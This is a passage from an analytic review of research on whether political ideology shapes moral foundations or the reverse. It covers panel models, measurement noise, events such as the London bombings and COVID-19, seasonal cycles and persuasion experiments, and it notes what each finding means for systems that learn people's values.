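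The two binding paths are nearly equal, but their effects would differ over time because ideology was much more stable than the foundations in the same study. Suppose we take the estimates at face value, with stability of .5 for foundations and .95 for ideology, and apply the equations five times, which covers eight to ten years. A person whose politics moves one standard deviation to the right ends up about .24 higher on the binding foundations, and most of the political shift remains. A person whose binding score rises by one standard deviation ends up about .19 more conservative, but only .08 of the original rise remains. A temporary moral change could therefore have a political effect that outlasts it. The model fitted the data badly, so these figures only illustrate how the coefficients combine.

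### Hatemi and colleagues' three samples

Hatemi and colleagues directly tested the causal order of morals and politics in three samples. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, the samples included more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies (a long-running academic survey of voters), more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. All completed some version of the MFQ and answered questions about their politics.

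The American election panel, from 2008, is the largest sample. The Australians answered between 2007 and 2011 and appear to come from the survey that Smith and colleagues already analysed, so their results are not an independent replication and may share the problems of its ten-item questionnaire. Hatemi and colleagues collected the Mechanical Turk data themselves, which let them choose the questions, but people who do paid tasks online are an unusual group.

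Penn State reports that moral foundations did not predict later ideology, while ideology was two or three times better at predicting later moral foundations. The researchers' summary for the *American Journal of Political Science* is more cautious, citing "consistent evidence" that political attitudes are stable over time but only "some evidence" that they predict moral foundations better than moral foundations predict them. Peter Hatemi also told Penn State that prediction does not prove causation.

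Haidt raised two objections when Olga Khazan interviewed him in September 2019 for her *Atlantic* article *What Your Politics Do to Your Morals*. He said that the Australian survey had not measured moral foundations validly, and that outside events such as Donald Trump's election might have changed people's politics in the other samples without changing their moral foundations. Hatemi replied that the Australian survey had used the measures recommended at the time, and that he and his colleagues had checked that the questionnaire performed the same way as the others.

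The objection about Trump cannot apply to the 2008 panel, which predates his election by eight years. It could apply to the Mechanical Turk sample, but an event that changed people's politics and not their morals should have made politics look less stable than morals. Hatemi and colleagues found that politics was more stable. Haidt's complaint about the Australian data is stronger, for the reasons given in the previous section.

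Hatemi and his colleagues give examples of politics overriding morals. White evangelicals, who often say they admire family values, voted overwhelmingly for Trump in 2016 despite reports of his affairs, and some Democrats who supported the #MeToo movement also supported Bill Clinton. Haidt agrees that people reason their way to what suits their side, but he describes this as coalition-building, in which voters accept a repugnant ally to beat an enemy.

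On Haidt's reading, an evangelical could vote for Trump and still care about purity as much as before. A machine that infers moral weights from choices would wrongly estimate that she cares little about purity if its features for each candidate include sexual conduct but leave out her dislike of the other party. It would then mispredict her choices about her own marriage or her children's schooling.

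### How noise can make politics look like the cause

Measurement error can also make politics look like the cause when it isn't. In a hypothetical country, people's moral foundations form in childhood and influence which party they favour at around twenty. Their morals and politics never change after that, and the true correlation between the two is .5. Researchers survey the adults twice, using a moral questionnaire with a reliability of .70 and an ideology scale with a reliability of .90.

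Noise lowers the correlation between the two measures to .5 × √(.70 × .90), or about .40. Call this r. Since nobody really changes, r is the same within a round and between rounds, and each measure's retest correlation equals its reliability. The ordinary formula for a regression with two predictors then gives:

b = r × (1 − reliability of the foundations measure) / (1 − r²)

d = r × (1 − reliability of the ideology measure) / (1 − r²)

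In this country, morals caused politics and nothing has changed since, yet b is about .14 and d is about .05. Politics therefore seems to predict changes in moral foundations about three times as well as foundations predict changes in politics.

This happens because moral scores are noisy, and a person's politics helps to predict their true score. Suppose a very conservative woman gets a surprisingly low loyalty score in the first round. Her conservatism suggests that her true score is higher, so she will probably score higher next time. In the model, her politics then appears to predict a change in her loyalty, even though only the error in her score changed. The table shows the same calculation for moral questionnaires of different quality.

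| Reliability of foundations measure | Reliability of ideology measure | Politics to foundations (b) | Foundations to politics (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .90 | .19 | .04 |
| .70 | .90 | .14 | .05 |
| .90 | .90 | .06 | .06 |

Dividing the first formula by the second gives b/d as the noise share of the foundations measure divided by that of the ideology measure. Haidt found an average reliability of .74 for the standard MFQ. With that figure and a reliability of .90 for ideology, the ratio is 2.6, so noise alone could produce about the same result as Penn State's "two or three times".

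That match doesn't prove that noise explains the result, and Hatemi and colleagues do not accept that the questionnaire was to blame. But checking that several versions of a questionnaire perform alike doesn't rule out this problem, because all the versions could be noisier than the ideology scale. A latent variable model can remove the noise if it describes the items correctly. When Smith and colleagues used one, their two binding paths came out nearly equal, but the model fit badly. The bias would run the other way in a survey that measured ideology with a single crude question and morals with a long questionnaire, making moral foundations look like the cause.

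### Separating people's usual levels from their changes

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model tries to avoid this kind of mistake by dividing each score into parts:

score = group average in that round + person's usual level + deviation from usual level

It then applies the cross-lagged equations only to the deviations, written here as f for the foundation and p for politics:

f₂ = a × f₁ + b × p₁ + error

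p₂ = c × p₁ + d × f₁ + error

The coefficients now describe change within a person. If a woman is now one unit more conservative than usual for her, b is how far above her own usual loyalty she will be later. A lifelong conservative who scores high on loyalty in every round doesn't deviate from her usual levels, so her answers don't help estimate b. In the imaginary country where nobody changes, people's usual levels would account for all the real differences between them. The deviations would contain only unrelated noise, so b and d would both average zero.

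This model, like the test for settled dispositions, needs at least three rounds of data. Smith and colleagues had only two, and the three-round panel that Rehren reanalysed has too few participants to estimate small effects well.

The choice of model can change the result, as it did in a study of openness to experience, the personality trait of liking novelty and new ideas. *Openness does not predict within-person changes in political beliefs* (Dolan, 2020) describes the study, in which Danny Osborne and Chris Sibley used nine rounds of a New Zealand survey with more than 17,000 people who took part at least three times. Conservatives scored lower on openness than liberals. In the ordinary cross-lagged model, openness appeared to come before conservatism. In the random-intercept model, changes in openness did not reliably predict later changes in conservatism, and changes in conservatism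 did not predict later changes in openness. Osborne called the apparent lead of personality over politics "largely a methodological artefact".

In a very large sample, Osborne and Sibley found that an apparent order of cause and effect depended on treating lasting differences between people as if they were changes. They did not measure moral foundations, so their result is not direct evidence on whether morals or politics comes first, but any claim about moral foundations that rests on the ordinary model could have the same flaw.

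The random-intercept model can also miss influence that came before the survey. If twenty years in a party slowly raise someone's concern for authority before the survey begins, the model treats the increase as part of that person's usual level, and b doesn't include the party's influence. Osborne makes a similar point about childhood. His participants were all at least 18, and he allows that personality at age five might affect which political attitudes appeal to someone in early adolescence. After that, openness and ideology could stay correlated even though changes in one no longer affect the other.

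A system that learns values can use differences between people to make a first estimate of a new user's moral weights. If she votes conservative, that improves the estimate of her concern for authority, whatever the cause of the link. But if she changes party after the system has estimated her weights, only evidence about change within people can help determine whether to revise them. A system that relied on the correlation between people would revise her weights whenever her vote changed, even though her morals might not have changed.

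### Voters and candidates in the 2016 election

Politics might shape morals by leading voters to adopt the moral outlook of a leader they admire. Kidd and Vitriol (2021), in *Moral Leadership in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, looked for this effect in a four-round survey between July and November 2016. Respondents completed a moral foundations questionnaire for themselves in July and again in late October. In September and October, they also completed it as Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump would, with each person randomly assigned one candidate. The last round recorded their votes. The questionnaire had two items for each of five foundations, which were combined into an individualizing score and a binding score, each from 0 to 1.

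Supporters tended to see their own morals in their candidate. Trump supporters who scored higher on binding concerns in July thought in September that Trump cared more about those concerns, and the same pattern held for individualizing concerns. Clinton supporters showed this pattern only for binding concerns. People's own scores did not significantly predict how they saw the opposing candidate.

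Kidd and Vitriol then estimated the paths in both directions with regressions like those in the cross-lagged model. They expected the candidate to influence the voter's morals more than those morals influenced the voter's view of the candidate.

| Supporters | Foundations | Own morals to later view of candidate | View of candidate to later own morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Individualizing | .33 | .32 |
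| Trump | Binding | .45 | .33 |
| Clinton | Individualizing | .41 | −.06 (not significant) |
| Clinton | Binding | .23 (not significant) | .20 (not significant) |

Suppose two Trump supporters had the same binding score in July, but in September one gave Trump the highest binding rating and the other gave him the lowest. The .33 in the last column means that, by late October, the first supporter's own score should be a third of the scale higher than the second's. Republicans thus appeared to revise both their own morals and their view of Trump's, while Democrats mainly revised their view of Clinton's. Contrary to the prediction, even Trump supporters' own morals affected their view of Trump's slightly more than the reverse.

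Each of these estimates rests on only about 85 to 93 people. For the binding foundations, the path from candidate to voter may be equally strong among both candidates' supporters, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from .15 to .51 for Trump supporters and from −.06 to .46 for Clinton supporters. The evidence for a difference is better for the individualizing foundations, where the intervals do not overlap.

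The timing of the survey also makes it hard to tell whether Trump changed his supporters' morals. Kidd and Vitriol measured people's own morals in July and their view of Trump in September. Suppose a supporter came to care more about authority in August, after a break-in on his street, and in September he saw the same concern in Trump. His September rating of Trump would then predict his higher authority score in October, although Trump had no part in the change. Measuring people's own morals in September would have helped rule this out. This problem doesn't affect the path from people's own morals to their view of Trump, because Kidd and Vitriol measured those morals before both ratings of Trump.

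Rating habits may also have affected the results. People's own binding and individualizing scores correlated at .63 in July, although the two groups of foundations are supposed to be largely distinct. Each score correlated less strongly with itself three months later, at .56 for binding and .46 for individualizing. Some people probably give high ratings to most moral statements, and they may do the same when they answer for a candidate. This could also explain why Clinton supporters' own scores rose more if they had given Trump higher moral ratings, even though few of them can have taken him as a moral leader. But a rating habit cannot explain everything, since Trump supporters' own scores were unrelated to their ratings of Clinton.

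Kidd and Vitriol suggest that heavy coverage of Trump's character may have given his supporters more chance to learn his moral views, while coverage of Clinton's private email server may have fixed people's impressions of her. They also found that voters' impressions of each candidate did not become more alike during the campaign, as they should have if voters were simply learning what the candidates stood for.

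People who said in July they were very likely to vote for their candidate ended up closer to that candidate morally than people who were less sure. On the 0-to-1 scale, the October gap was about .18 smaller for people with the highest stated likelihood than for those with the lowest, after adjusting for the earlier gap. This held for both groups of foundations. Kidd and Vitriol had also expected a smaller gap among people who saw their party membership as a matter of moral conviction, but did not find one.

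The survey ended just after the election, so it could not show whether these shifts lasted. A system that learned a committed supporter's morals in October might therefore have recorded enthusiasm that faded by spring. It would do better to also collect evidence well away from elections, and to treat changes seen only during a campaign as provisional.

### Evidence that values change political positions

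The best panel evidence that morals influence politics concerns traditionalist and egalitarian values, which resemble moral foundations but are not the same. In *The Impact of Values on Issue Stances*, Vishwanath (2025) used six American panel surveys from 1992 to 2020 to test how these values affect people's positions on issues. He found that the values led individual voters to change their positions over time, and that their effects were at least as large as those of party and ideology in every model he tried.

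Vishwanath also looked at policies that were just becoming prominent, welfare reform in the 1990s and transgender policies in the 2010s. These cases make it harder to argue that people chose their values to justify their stance. A man who cared about tradition before he had heard much about transgender policy can't have adopted that value to defend his position on it. He may still have taken the value from his party years earlier, so it matters that values did at least as well as party and ideology in these comparisons.

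This finding and that of Hatemi and colleagues could both be true, because politics could come before morals at one stage and after them at another. Hatemi and colleagues asked about political ideology and moral foundations, while Vishwanath asked about specific issues and two broad values. A person could take her general position between left and right from her parents, come to value tradition partly because of it, and then use that value to judge a new policy.

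The two values are also closer to politics than some moral foundations are. American surveys typically measure traditionalism by asking whether people agree with statements such as that newer lifestyles are contributing to the breakdown of society. Someone who agrees has already expressed a view on issues that parties campaign on, so it is less surprising that the answer predicts a later view on transgender policy. By contrast, thinking it right to stand by a guilty relative has no obvious bearing on any current bill. Vishwanath's results therefore support the idea that broad values guide political choices, but they do not show that loyalty or authority guides them equally well.

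Earlier research on voters is also mixed. Kidd and Vitriol cite the political scientist Paul Goren, who argued that Americans have stable preferences on limited government, traditional morality and military strength, and that even voters with no coherent ideology use these preferences to choose candidates. They also cite evidence that white Americans have adjusted their racial attitudes to fit their party when party conflict was high. How much politics shapes a person's values may therefore depend on the value and on how prominent party conflict is at the time.

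### Why politics might come first

One explanation for why politics would change before morals is motivated cognition, the tendency to reach conclusions that meet a psychological need. People who dislike uncertainty or feel threatened may want the existing order to be right and secure. Conservative politics is a way to defend that order, and ideas about loyalty, obedience and purity help to justify it. On this account, people use the binding foundations partly to justify political commitments they already have. Social psychologists tested this in two studies and found that binding scores correlated with needs to reduce uncertainty and threat and with a tendency to justify the social system. Individualizing scores correlated with empathy and were generally unrelated to those needs.

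This fits the one asymmetry that Smith and colleagues found, since politics and morals predicted each other slightly for the binding foundations and hardly at all for the individualizing ones. But motivated cognition explains only why politics predicted morals, not why morals also predicted politics.

The two studies cannot establish the order either, because they relied on correlations between measures taken at about the same time. Researchers use path models to estimate the strength of assumed effects between variables, but the data often do not determine the direction of an effect. If the need for security directly affects both ideology and binding morals in a model, the model fits exactly as well whether ideology affects binding morals or binding morals affect ideology. It fits equally well if neither affects the other, as long as the model allows their remaining causes to be correlated.

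The third possibility has some support from the ten-year study of Australian twins described in the previous section. Changes in personality had little effect on political attitudes over that decade, and whatever the two had in common was already present early in life.

If a need for security drives both morals and politics, a period of threat could make someone more concerned with authority and more conservative at the same time. A learning system that saw both changes might treat them as two separate signs that her values had shifted, even though both came from the same fear and might fade when it did. To avoid this, the system would need evidence about her circumstances, such as a recent burglary on her street, as well as her choices.

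## Experiments and public events that shift moral foundations

If threat changes people's morals, their concern for loyalty and authority should rise after a terrorist attack or at the start of an epidemic. Researchers have compared moral scores before and after both kinds of event. Others have run experiments, rewording moral questions or giving people arguments to read.

A higher score after an event can have several explanations. Suppose a woman in London rates loyalty to her country higher in the month after a bombing. She may have come to care more about her country, and may go on doing so for years. Or the attack may have made her country more salient, so that her rating drops again once news coverage fades. Or she may read the question differently that month, taking loyalty to mean standing by the victims when she would normally think of flags and football. A system that learns her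 values should revise its long-term estimate only in the first case.

### The 2005 London bombings

On 7 July 2005, four men killed 52 people and injured 770 in bomb attacks on London's Underground and buses. *Boosting Belligerence* (Van de Vyver, Houston et al., 2016) compared two nationally representative surveys of the British public, with 2,031 respondents in total, one from about six weeks before the attacks and one from a month after. The surveys did not include the MFQ, so the study used a single statement as a proxy for each of four foundations and had no measure of purity. Respondents rated "I feel loyal to Britain despite any faults it may have" for loyalty and "There should be equality for all groups in Britain" for fairness, both from 1 to 5.

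After the bombings, average agreement among people on the left was .21 points higher on loyalty and .19 points lower on equality. Among people on the right, the changes were only .01 and .02. Neither care nor authority changed significantly in either group, although a need for security ought to affect authority as much as loyalty. Before the bombings, people on the right had scored only about a quarter of a point higher on loyalty than people on the left, so the shift closed most of the gap.

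The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show that any individual changed. A rise of .2 in the average could result from larger rises in some people and falls in others, so a machine could not use it to determine whether to raise or lower its estimate for a particular person.

It is even possible that nobody's moral foundations changed. Each survey asked people afresh whether they were left-wing or right-wing, and gave the traditional Labour Party as its example of the left. Labour was in government at the time, so the attacks may have led some very patriotic centrists to rally to the government and call themselves left-wing. If the left averaged 3.8 on loyalty in May, and newcomers who all scored 5 made up a sixth of it by August, its average would rise to 4.0 without anyone's loyalty changing. An influx that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the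 shift.

To see how long the change lasted, Van de Vyver and colleagues used the British Social Attitudes Survey. It had no matching questions on loyalty or equality, so they looked at attitudes to immigrants, which had also hardened on the left after the bombings. The correlation between these attitudes and political orientation was .19 before the attacks and .09 a month after. It was back to .19 in a survey that began that August, and was still .19 in 2008. If loyalty and equality followed the same course, the attacks changed their salience for a few months at most. Van de Vyver and colleagues acknowledge that the same figures would also appear if the sample from the month after the attacks was unusual.

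The equality result may also reflect a change in how people read the statement. Someone asked in May about equality for "all groups in Britain" might have thought of women or disabled people. In August, with the bombers in the news, the same person might have thought of extremist organisations and so agreed less strongly, without caring any less about fairness.

### The COVID-19 pandemic

The London result fits the reactive-liberals hypothesis, which is that conservatives feel under threat most of the time, so a new threat mainly affects liberals and makes them think more like conservatives. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. In one, liberals became more patriotic after a threat and conservatives did not, while in another, liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative.

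Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement*, tested the idea by surveying the same people before and after the pandemic began. They had given versions of the MFQ to American online workers in September 2019 and February 2020 for unrelated reasons. They then invited everyone back, and 237 people answered again between mid-March and early May 2020. They expected binding scores to rise, especially among liberals and among those who felt most threatened by the virus.

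No foundation's average moved by more than .04 standard deviations. Liberals showed no consistent shift, and neither did people who worried most about the virus. The result for purity matters most, because moral foundations theory traces purity to avoiding infectious disease. The upper end of the confidence interval for purity was an increase of about 0.1 points on the six-point scale.

The study's timing is a weakness. Only 73 people took the full questionnaire in both rounds, and their second round ran from 12 to 15 March 2020, days before the first statewide lockdown. The rest answered later, when the threat was more real, but they took shortened versions, some with one item per foundation. Vartanova and colleagues report average changes, which could again hide rises and falls in individuals.

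Other studies of the pandemic also found little change. Vartanova and colleagues cite surveys of the same people before and during it. Right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to submit to authority and punish those who defy it, rose by about .15 standard deviations in Poland and .05 in Britain. In an experiment in Poland and the United States, reminders of the virus made people more anxious but no more socially conservative.

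These results count against a general rule that threat makes liberals resemble conservatives. They do not show that the London finding was wrong, because the countries, questions and threats all differed. Fear of a virus gives people less reason to think about loyalty than fear of terrorists does, because a virus has no nationality. Vartanova and colleagues themselves cite a laboratory experiment in which liberals who wrote about the September 11 attacks then scored higher on the binding foundations. That effect appeared within a single session, as we would expect if the writing task brought loyalty and authority to mind.

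### Unemployment and what counts as moral

The changes described so far are in how strongly people endorse a foundation. People can also change their minds about whether a foundation is a moral matter. For example, an employee may do everything her manager says because she is afraid of losing her job, not because she thinks disobedience is wrong. If she came to think it was wrong, she would have moralized authority, even though she might behave exactly as before.

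The MFQ mixes the two, since its relevance items come close to asking what people moralize, while its agree-or-disagree statements are closer to endorsement.

Chang, Chiang and Wang (2025), in *Under renovation*, looked for changes in moralization during the recession that began in late 2007. They analysed 459 million Reddit posts from October 2007 to December 2012. They used a dictionary of moral words to identify whether each post mentioned any of the five foundations, and whether it used general moral words such as "moral". They then compared monthly changes in the percentage of posts in each category with changes in the US unemployment rate.

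Rising unemployment did not predict more or fewer posts about any foundation. It did predict how closely talk of authority moved with general moral talk. With changes measured in percentage points, their estimate was:

link between authority and general morality = 0.61 + 1.84 × (change in unemployment − average change)

In February 2009, when unemployment rose fastest, an increase of one percentage point in posts mentioning authority would go with an increase of 1.48 points in posts using general moral words. In October 2010, when unemployment fell fastest, the corresponding figure was −0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fairness was more closely tied to general morality when unemployment was falling, although this result just missed significance in a check that allowed for dependence between months. Care, loyalty and purity showed no such change.

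Chang and colleagues conclude that societies redefine morality to suit their circumstances, treating hierarchy as a moral matter when they need stability, and fairness as a moral matter when there is more to share. If that is right, the change reverses within a few years as the economy recovers. The same questionnaire answer about authority could also express a moral conviction during a slump but only a preference in better times.

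The analysis reduces 459 million posts to 62 monthly changes, so there is much less evidence than the number of posts suggests. The authority words and moral words may also have come from different people. In a month of mass layoffs, for example, some users might complain about their bosses while others, in different threads, call bankers immoral. Both monthly percentages would then rise, even though nobody had linked authority with morality. The dictionary counts words for both obeying and rebelling as mentions of authority. Because the study counts words, its finding that unemployment left the foundations unchanged does not mean that people's MFQ scores would have stayed the same.

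Chang and colleagues also mention an unpublished analysis of President George W. Bush's annual addresses to Congress. It found that Bush presented loyalty as part of what is right in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, but not in 2001. Speechwriters choose their words for political effect, so this is better evidence of what leaders moralize in public than of what citizens believe.

### A seasonal cycle

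Moral scores also appear to vary with the time of year. Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analysed 232,975 American responses to the MFQ that YourMorals.org collected between 2011 and 2020. Binding scores were highest around March and September and lowest around June and December, a cycle that appeared in every year except 2019. Individualizing scores had no consistent cycle.

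Hohm and colleagues tested for the pattern with a curve that rises and falls twice a year, y = sin(4πx/52), where x is the week number. The curve correlated .08 with individual binding scores, so the season accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between responses. If responses were spread evenly over the year, that correlation would mean a difference of about .23 standard deviations between a peak and a trough. This is surprisingly large for three months, given that Zakharin and Bates estimate a difference of .78 between people aged 18 and 80.

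The season explained much more of the variation in weekly averages, about 14 per cent, because averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the differences between individuals. Averaging should also remove most of the random noise, so something else must explain much of the remaining 86 per cent. One likely cause is that different kinds of people visited the site in different weeks.

Different people responded each week, so the cycle could reflect changes in who responded, which was also the problem with the London surveys. Hohm and colleagues checked for this in another 24,199 responses from 2021 and 2022. Women responded more often in spring, and older and wealthier people more often in summer and winter. The cycle was not statistically significant in the raw data, but it became stronger and significant after they adjusted for age, gender, income, religiosity and politics, so those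 characteristics are less likely to have produced it.

Other differences between visitors could still matter. The peaks fall in term time and the troughs around the holidays. If teachers set the questionnaire as coursework, more of the visitors in March and September would be there because they had to be rather than out of interest in moral psychology. Adjusting for age and politics would remove only part of that difference. Researchers would have to follow the same people through the year to settle the question.

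Hohm and colleagues suggest that anxiety partly explains the seasonal cycle, since anxiety followed a similar cycle in questionnaires and Google searches. But it accounted for less than a tenth of the seasonal effect when they measured it with questionnaires and about a fifth when they used searches. The cycle in binding scores also appeared in Canada and Australia. The Australian data cannot separate the effects of weather and the calendar, because a cycle with peaks six months apart looks the same when the seasons are reversed. In Britain, binding scores dipped only in summer.

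A follow-up with a different questionnaire partly replicated the cycle. Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) analysed 31,981 American responses to the Schwartz Value Survey in *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*. In this survey, people rate how important things such as politeness and wealth are to them. The researchers expected conformity, tradition and security to follow the same cycle as the binding foundations. Conformity did, peaking in February and March and again, less strongly, in August and September. The evidence for tradition and security was weaker, and anxiety-related searches did not clearly predict any of the values. The data again came from YourMorals.org, and the researchers could not adjust for different people responding at different times, so the replication does little to rule out changes in the site's visitors as an explanation for the cycle.

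If the seasonal cycle is real, people return to a settled level every few months. If a machine measured someone's concern for loyalty only in March and June, her usual low in June could look like a lasting decline.

### College and parenthood

Going to college, unlike an attack, an epidemic or a season, can change a person's circumstances permanently. *College and the “Culture War”* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) estimates how higher education affects moral attitudes, using four rounds of the National Study of Youth and Religion, an American survey that followed people from adolescence. According to the sociology website The Society Pages, people who went to college became more concerned for others, less concerned with social order, and less inclined to think that right and wrong depend on one's point of view.

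These attitudes are not MFQ scores, but concern for others resembles care, and concern for social order resembles authority. The drop in relativism suggests that college also strengthens students' sense that their views are moral ones, so it may change what they moralize as well as what they endorse.

Broćić and Miles measured attitudes both before and after people enrolled, so differences that already existed at 17 cannot explain the result, but differences in how their attitudes would have changed without college still could. The daughter of two professors might have grown more liberal in her twenties even if she had gone straight into a job. Campbell (2015) describes a study that compared siblings to control for family background. It found that college had no effect, or a negative one, on how much support people gave and received. The researchers suspected that family background often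 explains what looks like an effect of college. They studied behaviour, not moral attitudes, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

The change Broćić and Miles found is the most likely of those considered here to be a lasting change in values, because it appeared over years in the same people. But the survey followed them only into early adulthood, and some graduates may return to their earlier values once they have jobs and children.

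Parenthood is harder to study in this way. Haidt's suggestion that people may value authority more after having children is plausible, but people who become parents already differ in religion and politics from those who don't. A convincing study would need scores from the same people before and after their first child, and from similar people who had none. Researchers can't randomly assign people to have children. They can ask randomly chosen people to imagine caring for a child, but that would test whether parental feelings have a temporary effect, and the more interesting question is whether parents' moral foundations change over twenty years.

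### Changing the group a question is about

Items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) often don't specify who is involved. Respondents rate how relevant it is to judging right and wrong whether "someone showed a lack of respect for authority", or whether someone betrayed "his or her group". They have to decide for themselves which authority or group to imagine, and liberals and conservatives may think of different ones.

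*Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group* (Stewart and Morris, 2021) reports three studies that reworded the MFQ so that its items concerned either people's own groups (ingroups) or other groups (outgroups). The items referred to these groups in the abstract in one study and named specific groups elsewhere. Liberals endorsed care and fairness more strongly when the items concerned an outgroup, while conservatives endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more strongly when they concerned an ingroup.

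Rewording a question does not change anyone's values. Stewart and Morris therefore show that foundation scores, and the political gap in them, depend partly on whom respondents have in mind. A trade unionist who would never cross a picket line may score low on loyalty because an MFQ item measures it by love of country. Her score would underestimate her loyalty to her coworkers.

The same effect could make politics appear to change people's moral foundations in a panel survey. Suppose a conservative thinks of the president when a questionnaire mentions authority. His authority score might fall after his party loses an election and recover when it wins again, even though his respect for judges, parents and police officers stays the same.

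A value learner could deal with this by estimating separate weights for loyalty to family, workmates and country. That would match Zakharin and Bates's finding that a model fits MFQ responses better when it separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country. But the learner would need to observe more of the person's choices to estimate each extra weight, and the weights for groups on which parties disagree would start to reflect the person's politics.

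### Arguments fitted to people's foundations

Experiments can also test whether moral foundations influence political opinions. If they do, an argument that appeals to a foundation someone cares about should persuade them more than one that doesn't. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested this on 375 American online workers who passed attention checks.

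Participants first rated nine positions from −100 to 100, including support for universal healthcare and opposition to pornography. A week later they rated them again in one of three randomly assigned groups. The control group saw no arguments, the second group read an individualizing argument for each position before rating it, and the third read a binding argument instead. For example, the individualizing argument about a policeman hitting a murder suspect was that the police should protect citizens from harm, while the binding argument was that punishment is for the courts and nobody may take the law into their own hands.

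The table gives the average change in agreement between the two ratings.

| | No argument | Binding argument | Individualizing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | 5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

Where the arguments worked, people moved about five points towards the position on a 200-point scale. Agreement fell by more than three points in the control group, so the arguments' estimated effect is between eight and nine points, less than 5 per cent of the scale. Individualizing arguments persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while binding arguments persuaded only conservatives.

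Foundation scores also predicted who changed their minds. Each extra point on the individualizing foundations was associated with 10.7 more points of opinion change among people who read individualizing arguments, and each extra point on the binding foundations with 6.9 more among those who read binding arguments. The scores did not predict opinion change in the control group, and political ideology had no additional predictive power once the scores were in the model. This is some of the better evidence that moral foundations measure more than party allegiance, but it isn't conclusive because participants filled in the MFQ after reading the arguments. Someone just persuaded by an argument about harm might have rated care higher as a result.

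That does not seem to have happened on a large scale, since average MFQ scores did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The arguments did change people's opinions on particular issues. With around 120 people in each condition, the study could have missed a small shift in their foundations.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Jansson and Strimling describe one that used one-sentence arguments to frame political positions in the language of each foundation. Liberals moved towards liberal positions even when the wording was binding, which should not have appealed to them. In another, an argument that Donald Trump was disloyal reduced conservatives' support for him more than an argument that he was unfair, but conservatives responded about equally to the two kinds of argument against Hillary Clinton. Jansson and Strimling's own binding arguments for three of the nine positions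 moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction, so the match between argument and foundation is not very reliable on any single issue.

Jansson and Strimling cite a study of 74 moral issues over 44 years, in which the balance of individualizing arguments for and against a position explained more than half of the variation in how fast public opinion moved, while binding arguments explained little. Opinions on an issue such as same-sex marriage could therefore change a great deal without any change in how much weight people give to care and fairness.

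A value learner could easily misclassify this kind of change as a change in values. In the Bradley-Terry model, an argument can change a person's beliefs about the options' features without changing his weights. Suppose a man's weight on care is 1.0, and he rates banning pornography 0.5 higher on care than allowing it. If nothing else matters to him, the log-odds that he supports a ban are 0.5, a probability of about 62 per cent. He then reads that the industry exploits women and raises the difference to 1.0, which increases the probability to 73 per cent. A learner that still uses a difference of 0.5 would estimate that his weight on care had doubled to 2.0, and would predict that he gives far more to charity than he does.

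Jansson and Strimling measured opinions immediately after people read the arguments and did not test whether the new opinions lasted. A system that recorded a reader's views at that point would need to ask again some weeks later. If the system had also written the arguments, it would have caused the change it was recording.

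## What choices, language and digital records show about moral foundations

Most of the evidence so far comes from questionnaires, but researchers have also looked for moral foundations in people's choices, actions and writing.

### Choosing between foundations

*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* introduces the Moral Foundations Conflict Task, in which people choose quickly between two short phrases. In some rounds they pick the better option, such as "Treat everyone equally" (fairness) or "Put family before yourself" (loyalty), and in others the worse one, such as being cruel (care) or being promiscuous (purity). There are 160 choices, 16 for each of the ten pairs of foundations. A person's score for a foundation is the proportion of times they chose it when it appeared. The designers hoped that the speed and variety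 would make it harder for people to fit their answers to their politics.

They gave the task and the MFQ to 700 British adults, who also placed themselves between liberal and conservative. The first three columns below give the correlations they found, with positive figures for politics meaning that conservatives scored higher. The last column shows how well choices predict MFQ scores among people with the same politics. It follows from the other three by the formula for a partial correlation:

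(choices–MFQ − politics–MFQ × politics–choices) / √((1 − politics–MFQ²) × (1 − politics–choices²))

| Foundation | Choices and MFQ | Politics and MFQ | Politics and choices | Choices and MFQ, same politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .37 | −.24 | −.24 | .33 |
| Fairness | .35 | −.30 | −.47 | .25 |
| Loyalty | .32 | .36 | .22 | .26 |
| Authority | .59 | .50 | .39 | .50 |
| Purity | .38 | .36 | .26 | .32 |

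A person's politics predicted their MFQ loyalty score slightly better than 64 choices involving loyalty did. This is partly because the MFQ is noisy, and perhaps also because its loyalty items are somewhat political. But the last column is well above zero for every foundation, so the choices contain information about people's morals beyond their general political position.

The designers claim that their task outperforms the MFQ and explains more variance, but their figures support this only for fairness. Political orientation, authoritarianism and support for group hierarchy together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in fairness on the task and 30 per cent on the MFQ. For the other four foundations, these three measures accounted for more of the variation on the MFQ than on the task, including 48 per cent against 17 for purity and 27 against 9 for loyalty. The task's model had better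 overall fit statistics, but those statistics are meant for comparing models of the same data, and the two models had different outcomes. A weaker link with politics could still be an advantage for value learning if the task filters out political self-presentation and is not just noisier.

The format also limits what the scores can show. Choosing one foundation means passing over another, so everyone's five scores add up to 2.5, and someone who cares intensely about all five foundations can have the same scores as someone who cares about none. A higher score on one foundation also means a lower total for the other four. Fairness on the task correlated −.52 with authority on the MFQ, a stronger link than its .35 correlation with fairness on the MFQ. A learner that used these choices to measure fairness would largely be measuring low regard for authority.

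In an earlier study, 75 students chose the foundation they had rated higher on the MFQ in 64 per cent of choices, where guessing would give 50. The designers also analysed how long each choice took, using a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence that ends once one option is far enough ahead. The tally grew faster when the two foundations were further apart in the person's MFQ ranking, and usually also when both were near the top. The designers take this as a sign that people draw on several distinct moral representations. But I expect a similar pattern for any five things people rank by importance, so this is weak evidence for five foundations in particular.

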